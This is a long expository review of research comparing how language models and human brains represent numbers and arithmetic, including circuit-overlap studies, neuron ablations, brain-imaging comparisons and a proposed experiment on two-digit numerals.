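The brain does have a periodic code for space. As an animal moves, neurons called grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that researchers could check whether models use error-correcting codes like those of grid cells when they add.

In the best-known findings, number neurons in monkeys and people either fire most for one number or change their firing steadily as the number grows, and neither pattern is periodic. But the experiments could easily have missed a periodic code for written numbers. Kutter's main experiment used the numbers 1 to 5 and Valério's brain scans used 0 to 5, ranges too short to show a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Valério's team also fitted each voxel's responses with a single-peaked curve, which cannot describe a repeating pattern. Roitman's monkeys saw up to 32 items, but they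 had no decimal notation to make ten special.

Recordings from people reading two-digit numerals would be a better test. A neuron that responded to a 7 in the units place would fire for 7, 17, 27 and so on, so its response would repeat every ten numbers. Such neurons are plausible, since response times suggest that people process tens and units partly separately. If they exist, the periodic code in language models would be fairly similar to the way people handle written digits, though not to the brain's approximate sense of quantity.

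## The view that language models separate arithmetic from language

The best evidence that the brain separates numbers from words comes from people who can calculate but can't use grammar, or who can speak but can't do mathematics. A language model would resemble the brain in this way if it used different components for arithmetic and for sentences. That would contradict at least one reading of the 2023 claim by Shah and colleagues. Since 2025, researchers have tested for this separation by comparing models' hidden states for arithmetic and for sentences, and by disabling parts of models.

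### Sums and sentences in the hidden states

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, gave six kinds of text to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They labelled two kinds as language and two as arithmetic. They kept the other two, which mix language and calculation, for a later test.

| Kind of text | Example | Label |
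|---|---|---|
| General text in five languages | A question about the nature of the world | Language |
| Questions with a numerical answer | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | Language |
| Sums in numerals | 3 × 1 − 2 = ? | Arithmetic |
| Sums in words | three times one minus two equals? | Arithmetic |
| Sums with a described number | The number of fingers in a peace sign, minus 1 | None |
| Word problems | How many bolts of fibre a robe takes | None |

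They trained a linear classifier on four fifths of the texts to distinguish language from arithmetic using the hidden state at each text's last token. In Gemma 2 9B, the model they describe in most detail, the classifier labelled the remaining texts with 100% accuracy at every layer after the embeddings.

The classifier failed on the embeddings because most of the texts ended in a question mark, which has the same embedding everywhere. Kisako and colleagues argue that the classifier therefore can't have relied on differences between tokens. But this only rules out differences in the last token. After one layer of attention, the hidden state at the question mark can already contain information about earlier tokens, and every sum included an equals sign or words like "minus" and "equals". The classifier could therefore succeed even if the model only kept track of which words it had just read.

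Perfect separation was also easy to achieve. The classifier distinguished general text from questions with numerical answers with 100% accuracy, but it did the same for sums in numerals and sums in words. By this standard, arithmetic is no more separate from language than "3 × 1 − 2" is from the same sum written in words. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so two consistent types of text will nearly always differ along some direction. General text was even easier to tell apart because, unlike the other five kinds, it didn't follow an instruction to answer only with numbers.

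The classifier grouped spelled-out sums with arithmetic, but the researchers had labelled those sums as arithmetic during training. Training it on sums in numerals and then testing it on sums in words would have been more informative. The researchers did run a similar test on the two mixed kinds of text, and the classifier labelled both as language at every layer, although both require calculation. Kisako and colleagues concluded that the models have many small regions for different task formats rather than one region for arithmetic. They called for interventions that would damage only language or only reasoning.

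### Switching off the language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, had already tried such an intervention. They adapted Fedorenko's method for finding a person's language areas, giving each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words. They then set to zero the activity of the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences (1,310 of about 131,000 units in Llama 3.1 8B). The scores below are averages over three language benchmarks.

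| Model | Intact | Language units off | Random units off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 56 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 45 | 75 |
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 38 | 60 |

The language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does. But AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without these units can't understand a question, so it fails any task posed in words. They conclude that the brain's separation of language from other abilities "is not evident in LLMs". The patients with aphasia could see sums in numerals without having to read a sentence. The study did not try the nearest equivalent, which would be to switch off a model's language units and give it bare sums such as "7 + 5 =".

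To find units specialised for demanding reasoning, the researchers compared how units responded to sums using numbers from 100 to 200 and to sums using numbers from 1 to 20. They switched off the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the harder sums, then gave the models multiple-choice mathematics questions. Phi-3.5 Mini's score fell from 40% to 32%, but rose to 42% when they switched off random units instead. Qwen2.5 3B's score fell from 49% to about 40% in both cases. Only three of the ten models showed signs of specialised units.

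This is weak evidence against specialisation. Each question had four options, and some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The method would also miss any unit that responds equally to easy and hard sums, as a general arithmetic unit might.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also doubt that AlKhamissi's team found a language network. Units are seldom at exactly zero, so forcing them there can damage a model in ways unrelated to the units' normal function. A few units also have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and a search for large differences tends to find them. This second objection is less convincing, because the team ranked units with a statistic that divides each difference by its spread, but the first still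 applies.

### How to find a circuit and compare two of them

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. In October 2026, Kisako and colleagues used the same method to compare arithmetic with language. It has four steps:

1. Pair each prompt with another of the same length that has a different answer, such as 2 × 12 + 3, which is 27, and 13 − 4 + 9, which is 18.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the signals that each attention head or MLP sends to later ones. Each of these connections is an edge.
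3. Estimate how much the answer to the first prompt would change if an edge carried its signal from the second prompt. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two signals by how sensitive the answer is to that edge, averaged over several blends of the two prompts. It avoids having to run the model separately for every edge.
4. Keep the edges with the largest estimated effects. Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% in their main analysis.

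They compared circuits in two ways. The simpler measure is overlap:

overlap = (edges in both circuits)/(edges in either circuit)

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 40, they contain 160 distinct edges in total, and the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random circuits that each contain 2.5% of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.013.

The other measure, cross-task faithfulness, tests whether the circuit for one task can do another. The researchers run the model on the first prompt of a pair but replace the signals on all edges outside the circuit with those from the second prompt. They then calculate:

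faithfulness = (s(circuit) − s(second))/(s(first) − s(second))

Here s is how much more strongly the model favours the first prompt's answer than the second's. Suppose the intact model favours 27 over 18 by 5 points on the first prompt and 18 over 27 by 5 points on the second, so s is 5 on the first and −5 on the second. If the circuit for sums gives an s of 1, its faithfulness is (1 + 5)/(5 + 5), or 0.6. If a circuit for grammar gives an s of −2.6, its faithfulness is 0.24, and the model still favours the wrong answer. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the edges outside the circuit normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

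### One language network or several circuits

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five tasks of formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five of functional competence, such as keeping track of which box contains an apple. The distinction comes from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), in which Mahowald and colleagues defined formal competence as the computations that people carry out in the language network.

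The median overlap was 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit, and only 0.15 between two formal circuits. In people, the same language areas respond to both grammar and word meaning, so a model with a similar network should show much more overlap among its formal circuits. When measured by faithfulness, however, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on functional tasks. Circuits of the same type may therefore share a few important edges, which have little effect on an overlap measure that counts all edges equally.

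Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models, and found that different types of agreement used the same units. A model could therefore share units across types of agreement without having one network for all of language.

Only one of the ten tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared required reasoning about numbers. The model was given a sentence about a war that began in 1842 and had to complete it with a later year. This involves comparing two numbers but no calculation, so the study provides little evidence about arithmetic.

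### The same sum in numerals and in words

Kisako and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate the task from the form of the text. They tested three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on ten tasks, with 500 pairs of prompts for each.

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in numerals | 2 × 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Sum in words | two times one plus three | five |
| Word problem | A story about ducks that lay 16 eggs a day | 18 |
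| Spelling out | Write 2 × 1 + 3 in words | two times one plus three |
| Reverse of spelling out | Write "two times one plus three" as a formula | 2 × 1 + 3 |
| Order of operations | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 × 5 | 2 × 5 |
| Sentence structure | The main word of the smallest phrase in "many students study" | students |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet … | are |
| Pronoun gender | The mother cried because … | she |
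| Category | roses, and other … | flower |

The models could do most of these tasks. Qwen3 8B got 91% of the sums right in numerals and 77% in words, and Llama 3.1 8B got 96% and 85%. Gemma 2 2B was weaker, at 67% and 41%.

Overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, but relatively high between sums in numerals and sums in words, and between the two spelling tasks. The pattern is clearer in the faithfulness scores. In the table, each row is a circuit in Qwen3 8B and each column is a task the researchers tested it on.

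| Circuit for | Sum in numerals | Sum in words | Spelling out | Agreement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sum in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums in numerals and in words were almost interchangeable. The circuit for sums in words even did slightly better on sums in numerals than the circuit extracted from those sums. Results for Llama were similar, with the two circuits scoring 0.52 and 0.58 on sums in numerals. The circuit for sums in words was useless for grammar, even though a sum written entirely in words looks like a sentence. This is much better evidence than the 2025 classifier provided, because the method had no information that the two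 kinds of sum belonged together.

### The same expression calculated or spelled out

The spelling tasks test whether the model uses the same circuit whenever it is given an arithmetic expression, whether it has to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 or write it out in words. In Qwen3 8B, the calculation circuit scored only 0.40 on writing expressions out, while that task's own circuit scored 0.98. The circuit the model uses therefore depends partly on what it has to do with the expression.

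The result is less clear in the other direction. The circuit for spelling out scored 0.48 on sums, which is 80% of the score of the circuit for sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that spelling out is easy enough to need fewer than 2.5% of the edges, so its circuit may include unrelated ones. When they kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, the spelling circuit did worse on sums, but removing edges would probably make a circuit worse at most tasks. Another explanation is that both tasks begin by identifying the numbers in the expression and use the same edges to do so.

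The scoring method may also have influenced the comparison, because it considered only the first token of each answer. To begin spelling out "2 × 12 + 3", a model only needs to turn the first number into "two". Qwen3 produces numerals one digit at a time, so for an answer of 27 its circuit only needs to favour the digit 2. Llama has a single token for 27 and shows a broadly similar pattern, so scoring by first digits can't explain the whole result. Kisako and colleagues also rescored four tasks using complete answers, and most of the pattern remained. However, the four tasks did not include sums in numerals, and they still used first tokens to find the circuits.

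### How separate the circuits are

In Qwen3 8B, arithmetic circuits contributed almost nothing to agreement, pronouns or categories. But the agreement circuit scored 0.24 on sums, about 40% of what the circuit for sums achieved. It scored barely higher, 0.25, on categories, which is also a language task. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few edges route information for many tasks. They don't report scores for random circuits of the same size, which would show how much any set of edges recovers. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories scored at most 0.09 on sums, so the separation was closer to complete in both directions.

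The 2025 classifier grouped word problems with language, but the circuit results group them with arithmetic. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for sums scored 0.80 on word problems, while the four circuits for linguistic tasks scored between 0.23 and 0.33. A text's hidden states can therefore resemble those of language even when the model relies on the components it uses for sums. However, the circuit for spelling out scored 0.78, so these tasks may share the need to keep track of numbers rather than to calculate. This result is also less certain than the one for simple sums because Qwen3 8B solved only 37% of the word problems.

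Kisako and colleagues included the two structure tasks because people show priming between the grammar of sentences and the structure of sums. They found no shared circuit for structure. The circuit for sentence structure scored 0.18 on the order of operations, and the circuit for the order of operations scored 0.14 on sentence structure. But these tasks asked the models to name parts of an expression or sentence. Someone can understand "many students study" without knowing what a constituent is, so a model might have a shared mechanism for structure that these tasks don't engage.

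The circuit for the order of operations also scored only 0.24 on sums, even though solving them correctly requires following that order. Kisako and colleagues suspect that models compute several terms at once, perhaps with rules of thumb, instead of working through an expression step by step. If so, arithmetic and language might be separate in models partly because models don't calculate the way people do.

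### Damage in larger models

The clearest double dissociation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The formal tasks included sums written in numerals and in words. For each task, they found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, then measured how disrupting them affected the other tasks.

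| Neurons disrupted | Average loss on other tasks of the same type | Average loss on tasks of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |

This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that models without language units could not do any verbal task. The results probably differ because the type of damage differed. Han and colleagues gave each neuron the value it would have had on a nearly identical prompt, for example 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. A neuron that helps the model read either prompt has about the same value in both, so replacing one value with the other does no damage.

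The search for important neurons has the same limitation, as do the circuit studies by Hanna's and Kisako's teams. All three look for activity that differs between two similar prompts. Components that process the phrase "the answer to" may be essential for solving a sum, but they would score near zero because they do the same thing in both prompts. These studies show that different components determine the answers to sums and to questions of grammar, but not that a model could calculate without the components that process text.

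Han and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also setting the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5 32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 points on the rest. Zeroing the formal reasoning neurons lowered scores by 6.2 points on other formal reasoning tasks and by 0.7 points on the rest. So the separation doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers disrupted the neurons, although they still chose which neurons to disrupt by comparing similar prompts.

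The separation is strongest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues disrupted 5% of the same model's neurons instead of 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43 points on tasks of the same type and by 17 on the others. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It looked for separate English and Chinese neurons in 17 models but found a full double dissociation in only five, and the results depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

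The separation may also depend on a model's ability. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, failed nearly all the reasoning tasks, and Han and colleagues found that its neurons did not form distinct groups for formal, physical and social reasoning. The models that Shah and colleagues studied were mostly about this size, so a claim that models have no separate machinery for numbers may have been more accurate for them than for larger models.

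### From arithmetic to numbers

A model could have separate machinery for arithmetic without representing numbers separately from words. The spelling tasks suggest that doing arithmetic differs from representing numbers, because the same expression led to different circuits depending on the instruction. Whatever those circuits share might be a representation of the numbers, or it might be a general ability to copy or translate parts of a prompt. Kisako and colleagues had no matching task with ordinary words, such as translating "cat" into French, that could distinguish between these possibilities.

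Han and colleagues identified important neurons from their activity at the last token before the answer. By then, a model may have finished processing the numbers and be computing its output, so their results are weak evidence of how it represents a number such as 86 where that number appears in the text. The neurons for formal reasoning also weren't specific to numbers, since arithmetic, logic and coding tasks shared many of them. In this respect the models resemble the brain, where areas that respond to arithmetic also respond to other difficult problems.

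Numbers also matter in tasks that researchers classify as language. Hanna's and Han's teams both used a test in which the model reads about one "trult", or some other invented noun, and then has to write the plural after "two". To do this, it has to represent "two" as more than one. Researchers classify the circuit for this task as linguistic, so even if the circuits for language and arithmetic were perfectly separate, the language circuits would still contain some information about number.

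The reverse also happens, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku used its feature for adding 6 and 9 to complete a journal citation. Most numbers in text are not part of a sum, and none of these studies tested how a model handles them when its arithmetic components are disabled. One could disable the circuit for sums and check whether the model still writes about a 7-year-old as a child and a 70-year-old as an adult. If it did, its knowledge of what those ages mean would not depend on that circuit.

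## What a resemblance between model and brain can show

A slide rule places each number at a distance from 1 that is proportional to its logarithm. The gaps between its marks for 1 to 9 would probably match the pattern in recordings from monkeys' number neurons closely. That match would show only that both space larger numbers more closely, not that a slide rule senses quantity. A match between a brain and a language model could be just as uninformative.

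Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from such matches. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models infer thousands of concepts from short descriptions. The resulting vectors fitted people's similarity judgements and patterns of brain activity, which Xu and colleagues consider evidence of biological plausibility. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) found that models matched brain scans of people reading sentences poorly, and they doubt that models represent sentence meaning as the brain does. Neither study was about numbers, but the claim that models have a human-like number line also depends on inferring similar representations from similar patterns.

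### Patterns with a common cause

Suppose that the way numbers occur together in text shapes both a model's vectors and people's associations. Suppose also that this co-occurrence correlates at 0.7 with the model's similarities and at 0.7 with the brain's. Even if nothing else connects the two, the model and the brain will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A researcher who has measured the co-occurrence can subtract its contribution with a partial correlation:

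partial correlation = (r(MB) − r(MC) × r(BC))/√((1 − r(MC)²) × (1 − r(BC)²))

Here M is the model, B the brain and C co-occurrence. If the model and the brain correlate at 0.60, controlling for co-occurrence reduces this to a partial correlation of 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22.

This correction removes only the causes that researchers have measured. If the brain learns about numbers from how they occur together, the correction also removes part of a genuine resemblance.

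The objects themselves could also be a common cause of the resemblance. Xu and colleagues also used judgements in which people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The vectors from Llama 3 70B predicted 52% of these choices, compared with 43% for an older set of word embeddings and 33% for guessing. The people saw no words, so they can't have been responding to the same text as the model. But apples and pears are alike both in photographs and in written descriptions, which could explain the match. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn from text alone how objects relate to each other, but much weaker evidence that the system represents them as a person does.

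Numbers have an even stricter structure than fruit. Any system that has learned to count will put 8 between 7 and 9, whatever it is made of.

A method of analysis can create a resemblance too. When Valério and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to draw the brain's responses to their twelve numbers in two dimensions, the number line came out curved. The line of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also curved, but the two curves may not reflect a shared design, because multidimensional scaling can bend a number line. This happens when similarity falls quickly with distance and then levels off, so that 0 is about as unlike 3 as it is unlike 5. A straight line can't show those similarities, so the method draws a curve. Valério and colleagues warn that their curve could be such an artefact, and principal component analysis of the same scans gave a simple ordering along one dimension.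 The evidence for Haiku's curve is stronger, because changing the model's position on it changed the model's predictions.

### The alphabet as a control

People also decide faster which of two letters comes later in the alphabet when the letters are far apart, like B and T, than when they are close, like S and T. Letters have an order but no magnitude. We would therefore expect a distance effect with any well-learned sequence, so finding one in a model doesn't show that the model represents magnitude.

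The published experiments on models' number lines come close to this control, but none includes it. Shah and colleagues tested only numbers. AlquBoj and colleagues used random letter strings, so alphabetical order played no part, and Cacioli's ordinary nouns have no natural order. Cacioli also tested a list of invented words, which is the closest of these to an alphabet, and the models' hidden states followed the list's order. This is a reason to expect that letters would produce a distance effect too.

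A researcher could easily test this by putting the letters A to I through the same procedure as the numbers 1 to 9. If the letters produced an equally strong distance effect, the high distance scores in the 2023 study would be evidence only of a learned order.

Testing for ratios would reveal more than testing for order. On a logarithmic line, 2 and 4 are as far apart as 4 and 8. The corresponding letters are B, D and H, and there is no obvious reason for the gap between B and D to equal the gap between D and H. If a model treated the two number gaps as equal but not the two letter gaps, it would have learned something about numbers beyond their order.

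Even this result would need a check on frequency. Writers label options and sections A, B and C far more often than G, H and I, so the early letters could spread out for the same reason that small numbers might. Some letters also have other uses, since "a" and "I" are words and x usually stands for an unknown. The researcher would have to count how often each letter appears as a label and compare the letter with a number that appears about as often.

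### Similarity as a stand-in for reaction time

Shah and colleagues used cosine similarity in place of reaction time. The theory of a noisy number line partly supports this choice, since it holds that comparisons are slow when the signals for two numbers overlap. But a model's vectors don't vary from trial to trial as those signals do, and a model uses the same number of layers to compare 8 with 9 as 1 with 9. If the vectors for 8 and 9 differ at all, later layers could in principle tell them apart every time.

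Cosine similarity also combines every direction in the vectors, while a comparison may depend on only one. Suppose a model represented each number with two entries: its value, and 10 if it is odd or −10 if it is even. The cosine similarity would be 0.81 for 1 and 9, and −0.16 for 8 and 9. Under the assumption, 8 and 9 should be easier to compare because their vectors are less similar. But if a component read only the first entry, the difference would be eight for 1 and 9, and only one for 8 and 9.

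The choice of similarity measure can also determine the result outside mathematics. Fodor and colleagues turned each sentence into a graph of concepts, then compared the same graphs using two different measures. One measure matched the brain relatively well and the other poorly.

Cacioli's experiments measured how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. This is an improvement because the measure depends on whichever directions the model uses to make the comparison. It can also vary among pairs that the model always gets right, as people's reaction times do.

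Confidence differs from speed, since people can be equally sure of two answers but take longer to give one of them. A model's preference can also depend on where each number appears in the question, as Mistral's did, so researchers need to present every pair in both orders. The measure is therefore safer for ranking pairs within one model than for comparing a model's values directly with people's.

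Researchers could also test the original assumption by checking whether cosine similarity predicts the model's preference from pair to pair. It might not in Llama's later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest but Cacioli's interventions had almost no effect.

### How far word statistics can go

In 2025, Samuel Debray and Stanislas Dehaene published a study in the journal *Cognition*, "Mapping and modeling the semantic space of math concepts". It compared people's judgements of mathematical concepts with GloVe vectors. The vectors accounted for 47% of the explainable variance, according to Debray and colleagues, who later used the same vectors in their brain-imaging experiment. (Explainable variance leaves out the variation that comes from noise in the judgements, which no theory could predict.)

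GloVe has one fixed vector for each word and no layers. It can't process sentences, compare numbers or add them. If it can account for nearly half of what is explainable, a large language model could match people fairly well without representing mathematics as they do. To show that the match reflects more than shared word statistics, a researcher therefore has to show that the language model does better than GloVe.

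In the imaging experiment, GloVe seemed to do better still, with an R² of 0.60 for judgements of 15 elementary concepts. Debray and colleagues suggest that the smaller, simpler set of concepts explains the increase. But judging by their reported statistics, the regression had three predictors, so GloVe may not account for all of the R². The regression also seems to have used all 225 cells of a 15-by-15 table, including the comparison of each concept with itself. Those 15 cells are easy to predict and would raise the R².

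The weaker fit to the brain is reported as significant only in temporal and frontal areas, although the abstract mentions parietal regions. So there is no good evidence yet that word statistics predict activity in the parietal lobe, the area most closely associated with magnitude.

For ordinary language, larger models do predict brain activity better than GloVe. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, recorded from electrodes in 10 epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute story. They used the hidden states of models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters to predict the activity at each word. Among the models they studied in most detail, both the smallest and the largest predicted this activity markedly better than GloVe did, even though the researchers had used GloVe to choose the 160 electrodes. An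 untrained version of the smallest model did worse than the trained one. Predictions improved with size up to about 7 billion parameters and then levelled off.

This kind of result depends on careful testing. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2024 reanalysis of data from a well-known study that had reported a nearly perfect match between models and brains. The reanalysis attributed much of the match to how the original study had split its data, and to simple regularities such as each brain measurement tending to resemble the one before it. Hong and colleagues reduced the data-splitting problem by testing their predictions on a continuous stretch of the story that they had not used for fitting.

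The benefit of size may not extend to numbers, since the larger models Shah and colleagues tested were no more human-like than the smaller ones.

### Reading and arithmetic in the same cortex

Researchers can also use a language model to compare two activities within the brain. Europa Press' *El cerebro utiliza algunas áreas distintas para las matemáticas y el lenguaje* (2026) describes such an experiment by Tomoya Nakai and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in November 2026. Thirty-two people solved mathematical problems and studied sentences while the researchers measured their brain activity.

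Nakai and colleagues built encoding models from the features of a large language model. To build an encoding model, researchers give a language model the same material that the participants see, then fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the language model's features. The formulas predicted activity in both tasks. Some regions of the cortex were specialised for mathematics or for language, while others handled both. In some regions, the degree of specialisation changed with the task.

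A report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, Венжега's *Ученые сообщили об общей для чтения и счета зоне мозга* (2026), appears to describe the same experiment. It says the overlap was clearest in area 55b of the left hemisphere. The activity of this area was more closely linked to language areas during reading and to areas involved in calculation during arithmetic.

Area 55b lies towards the back of the left middle frontal gyrus. In Fedorenko's 2011 experiment, the one language area that responded to arithmetic was also in that gyrus, so the new finding may extend this known exception rather than overturn the general separation between language and arithmetic. Area 55b could also serve the same general function in both tasks, such as holding a sequence in mind, even though it works with different brain areas in each.

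Other imaging has found a wider overlap. In *Crossroads in the Learning Brain*, children and adults judged rhymes and did arithmetic, and the two tasks produced similar patterns of activity in frontal and temporal language areas. The similarity was greater for large problems than for small ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because people tend to know the answers to small problems by heart. Perhaps people talk themselves through harder sums, which would involve the sounds of words without requiring memorised phrases.

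Nakai's experiment gives evidence about whether the brain separates numbers from words, but little about whether a language model represents numbers as the brain does. A formula can predict brain activity from any feature that varies with that activity, including the length or difficulty of a problem. To learn which features matter, researchers have to choose material in which the features vary independently.

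### When the words stay the same

Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 sentences in six groups. The sentences within each group used largely the same words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". A model that mostly represents vocabulary will represent these two sentences nearly identically, although they describe different events.

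Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner. When the researchers compared all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every type of model correlated positively with activity in the language network, since most pairs differ in their words. They then looked only at the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same group. For those pairs, the table gives the correlations with that activity and with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

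| | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring word order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as agent or recipient | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | |

The correlation for transformers was negative because they gave high similarity scores to sentences with swapped roles, while the brain's responses to those sentences were relatively different. The two models that explicitly track roles did better. Fodor and colleagues correctly predicted the results for the averaged word vectors, the transformers and the role-based vectors, which makes those results more convincing. They made no prediction for the graph.

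People's ratings, in the last row, were highly consistent, yet they didn't match the brain activity either. A poor match therefore doesn't show that transformers understand sentences differently from people. It seems more likely that the scans captured only part of what people know about a sentence, or captured other things as well. The graph model, for instance, matched best in the visual cortex, although the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers controlled for visual similarity.

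The mismatch also doesn't show that transformers lack information about roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's, higher than any of the vector or graph models. GPT-4 also assigned the roles that the most successful model depended on. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers can represent roles. The evidence better supports their narrower claim that transformers don't combine this information into a brain-like representation of the whole sentence.

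Studies of the numbers 1 to 9 have the same problem as the comparison of all 5,778 pairs. Larger numbers in this range are generally less frequent and come later in the counting sequence, so a system that follows size, frequency or counting order alone will appear to follow the other two. Studies that control for these properties could show whether a good match between model and brain is real.

### An experiment that could decide between the views

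The most direct test would compare a large language model's number vectors with recordings from number neurons or with the parietal map. None of the work on models' number lines, helices or circuits includes that comparison. The nearest substitute is the GloVe analysis by Debray and colleagues.

Researchers could make a first comparison without new scans, because Valério and colleagues have posted their data online. They could take a model's hidden states for the same twelve numbers and test whether 1/4 is closer to 0 than to 4, as it was in the brain. But twelve numbers give only 66 pairs, and the scans are noisy. Across the areas that respond to mathematics, voxels' preferred integers in one run correlated at only 0.28 with those in the other, so no model could predict these preferences well.

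A stronger experiment would use two-digit numerals for which the competing views predict different results. The table compares 49 with four other numbers. The last column shows how many steps separate the last digit of 49 from the last digit of each number on a ten-position dial.

| Compared with 49 | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance | Steps on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
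| 44 | 0.11 | 1 | 5 |
| 59 | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| 79 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |

The order of 44, 50, 59 and 79 by distance from 49 depends on how distance is measured. On a logarithmic number line, 50 is the closest and 79 the furthest. By edit distance, 50 is the furthest because both digits differ, and the other three are tied with one different digit each. On a dial of last digits, 59 and 79 are the closest because they also end in 9, and 44 is directly opposite. With enough comparisons like these, researchers could estimate how much each kind of distance contributes to a model's hidden states and to the brain's responses.

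The experiment would have these parts:

1. People compare the numerals in one task and judge whether they are odd or even in another, while researchers record from the parietal lobe. Each numeral is the larger of its pair half the time, so the brain can't produce the right order merely by associating some numerals with the answer "larger".
2. A language model does the same tasks with the same pairs. The researchers record its hidden states and how strongly it prefers each answer.
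3. The researchers test whether the hidden states predict the brain's responses better than GloVe, an untrained model, the frequency of each numeral and a plain logarithmic scale.
4. They repeat the comparison with letters, where there is order but no quantity.
5. They remove the magnitude directions from the model, and then the periodic ones, and check in each case which of the model's answers change and how much worse it predicts the brain.

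If the logarithmic scale predicted the parietal recordings as well as the model did, the model's match would be no more impressive than that of a slide rule, which also has a logarithmic scale. If the model did better only because of its periodic directions, the brain would probably have a code for digits too, and the claim that models represent numbers differently from the brain would be in serious doubt. If removing those directions left the prediction unchanged but ruined the model's arithmetic, that claim would look much stronger.

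These steps still couldn't rule out a common cause in what people and models have read. Researchers can't control what people have already read, but they can control how people and models learn something new. They could teach people invented symbols for quantities, as Krajcsi's group did, and train models on the same symbols in the same proportions. For half the participants and half the models, the symbols for large quantities would appear more often than those for small ones. If the models' vectors then changed with frequency while the parietal responses continued to follow quantity, the resemblance between them would have come from the text.

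## The view that weak number representation causes errors

People who think that language models represent numbers badly often point to the models' mistakes with numbers. This argument requires that models make errors with numbers, that the errors match the way models represent numbers, and that changing the representation removes the errors. Only the last condition shows that the representation causes the errors, because without it both could come from something else, such as the training text.

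### Choosing a test tube

Marjieh and colleagues tested whether a number's spelling could lead their six models to a wrong decision. In one question, the model needs a compound with a concentration of about 785 parts per million, but the only test tubes available contain 685 and 791. The researchers built each question in three steps:

1. Draw three digits at random to make the target, such as 785.
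2. Subtract 1 from the first digit to make the misleading option, 685, which shares two digits with the target.
3. Keep the target's first digit and add two new digits that appear in neither number. This makes the correct option, 791.

They made 6,474 questions with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers, and presented the options in both orders. The table shows how often three of the models chose the misleading option.

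| Model | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rates of the six models and Llama 3.1 8B the highest. Llama's 47% is hard to interpret because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, while one that relied only on spelling would always be wrong. Separating guessing from reliance on spelling would have required questions in which neither option looked like the target. In some questions, the two options were also almost equally far from the target. For a target of 999, the options could be 899 and 911, which are 100 and 88 away.

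The errors don't match the similarity ratings very well either. Spelling affected GPT-4o's ratings of how similar two numbers were much more than it affected Llama 3.1 70B's. Yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube, while Llama chose wrongly in 11% of the three-digit questions. A model can apparently mix value and spelling when it rates similarity and still use the value when it makes a decision.

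All six models date from 2024 and answered without extended reasoning. Marjieh and colleagues expect that reasoning could change the results.

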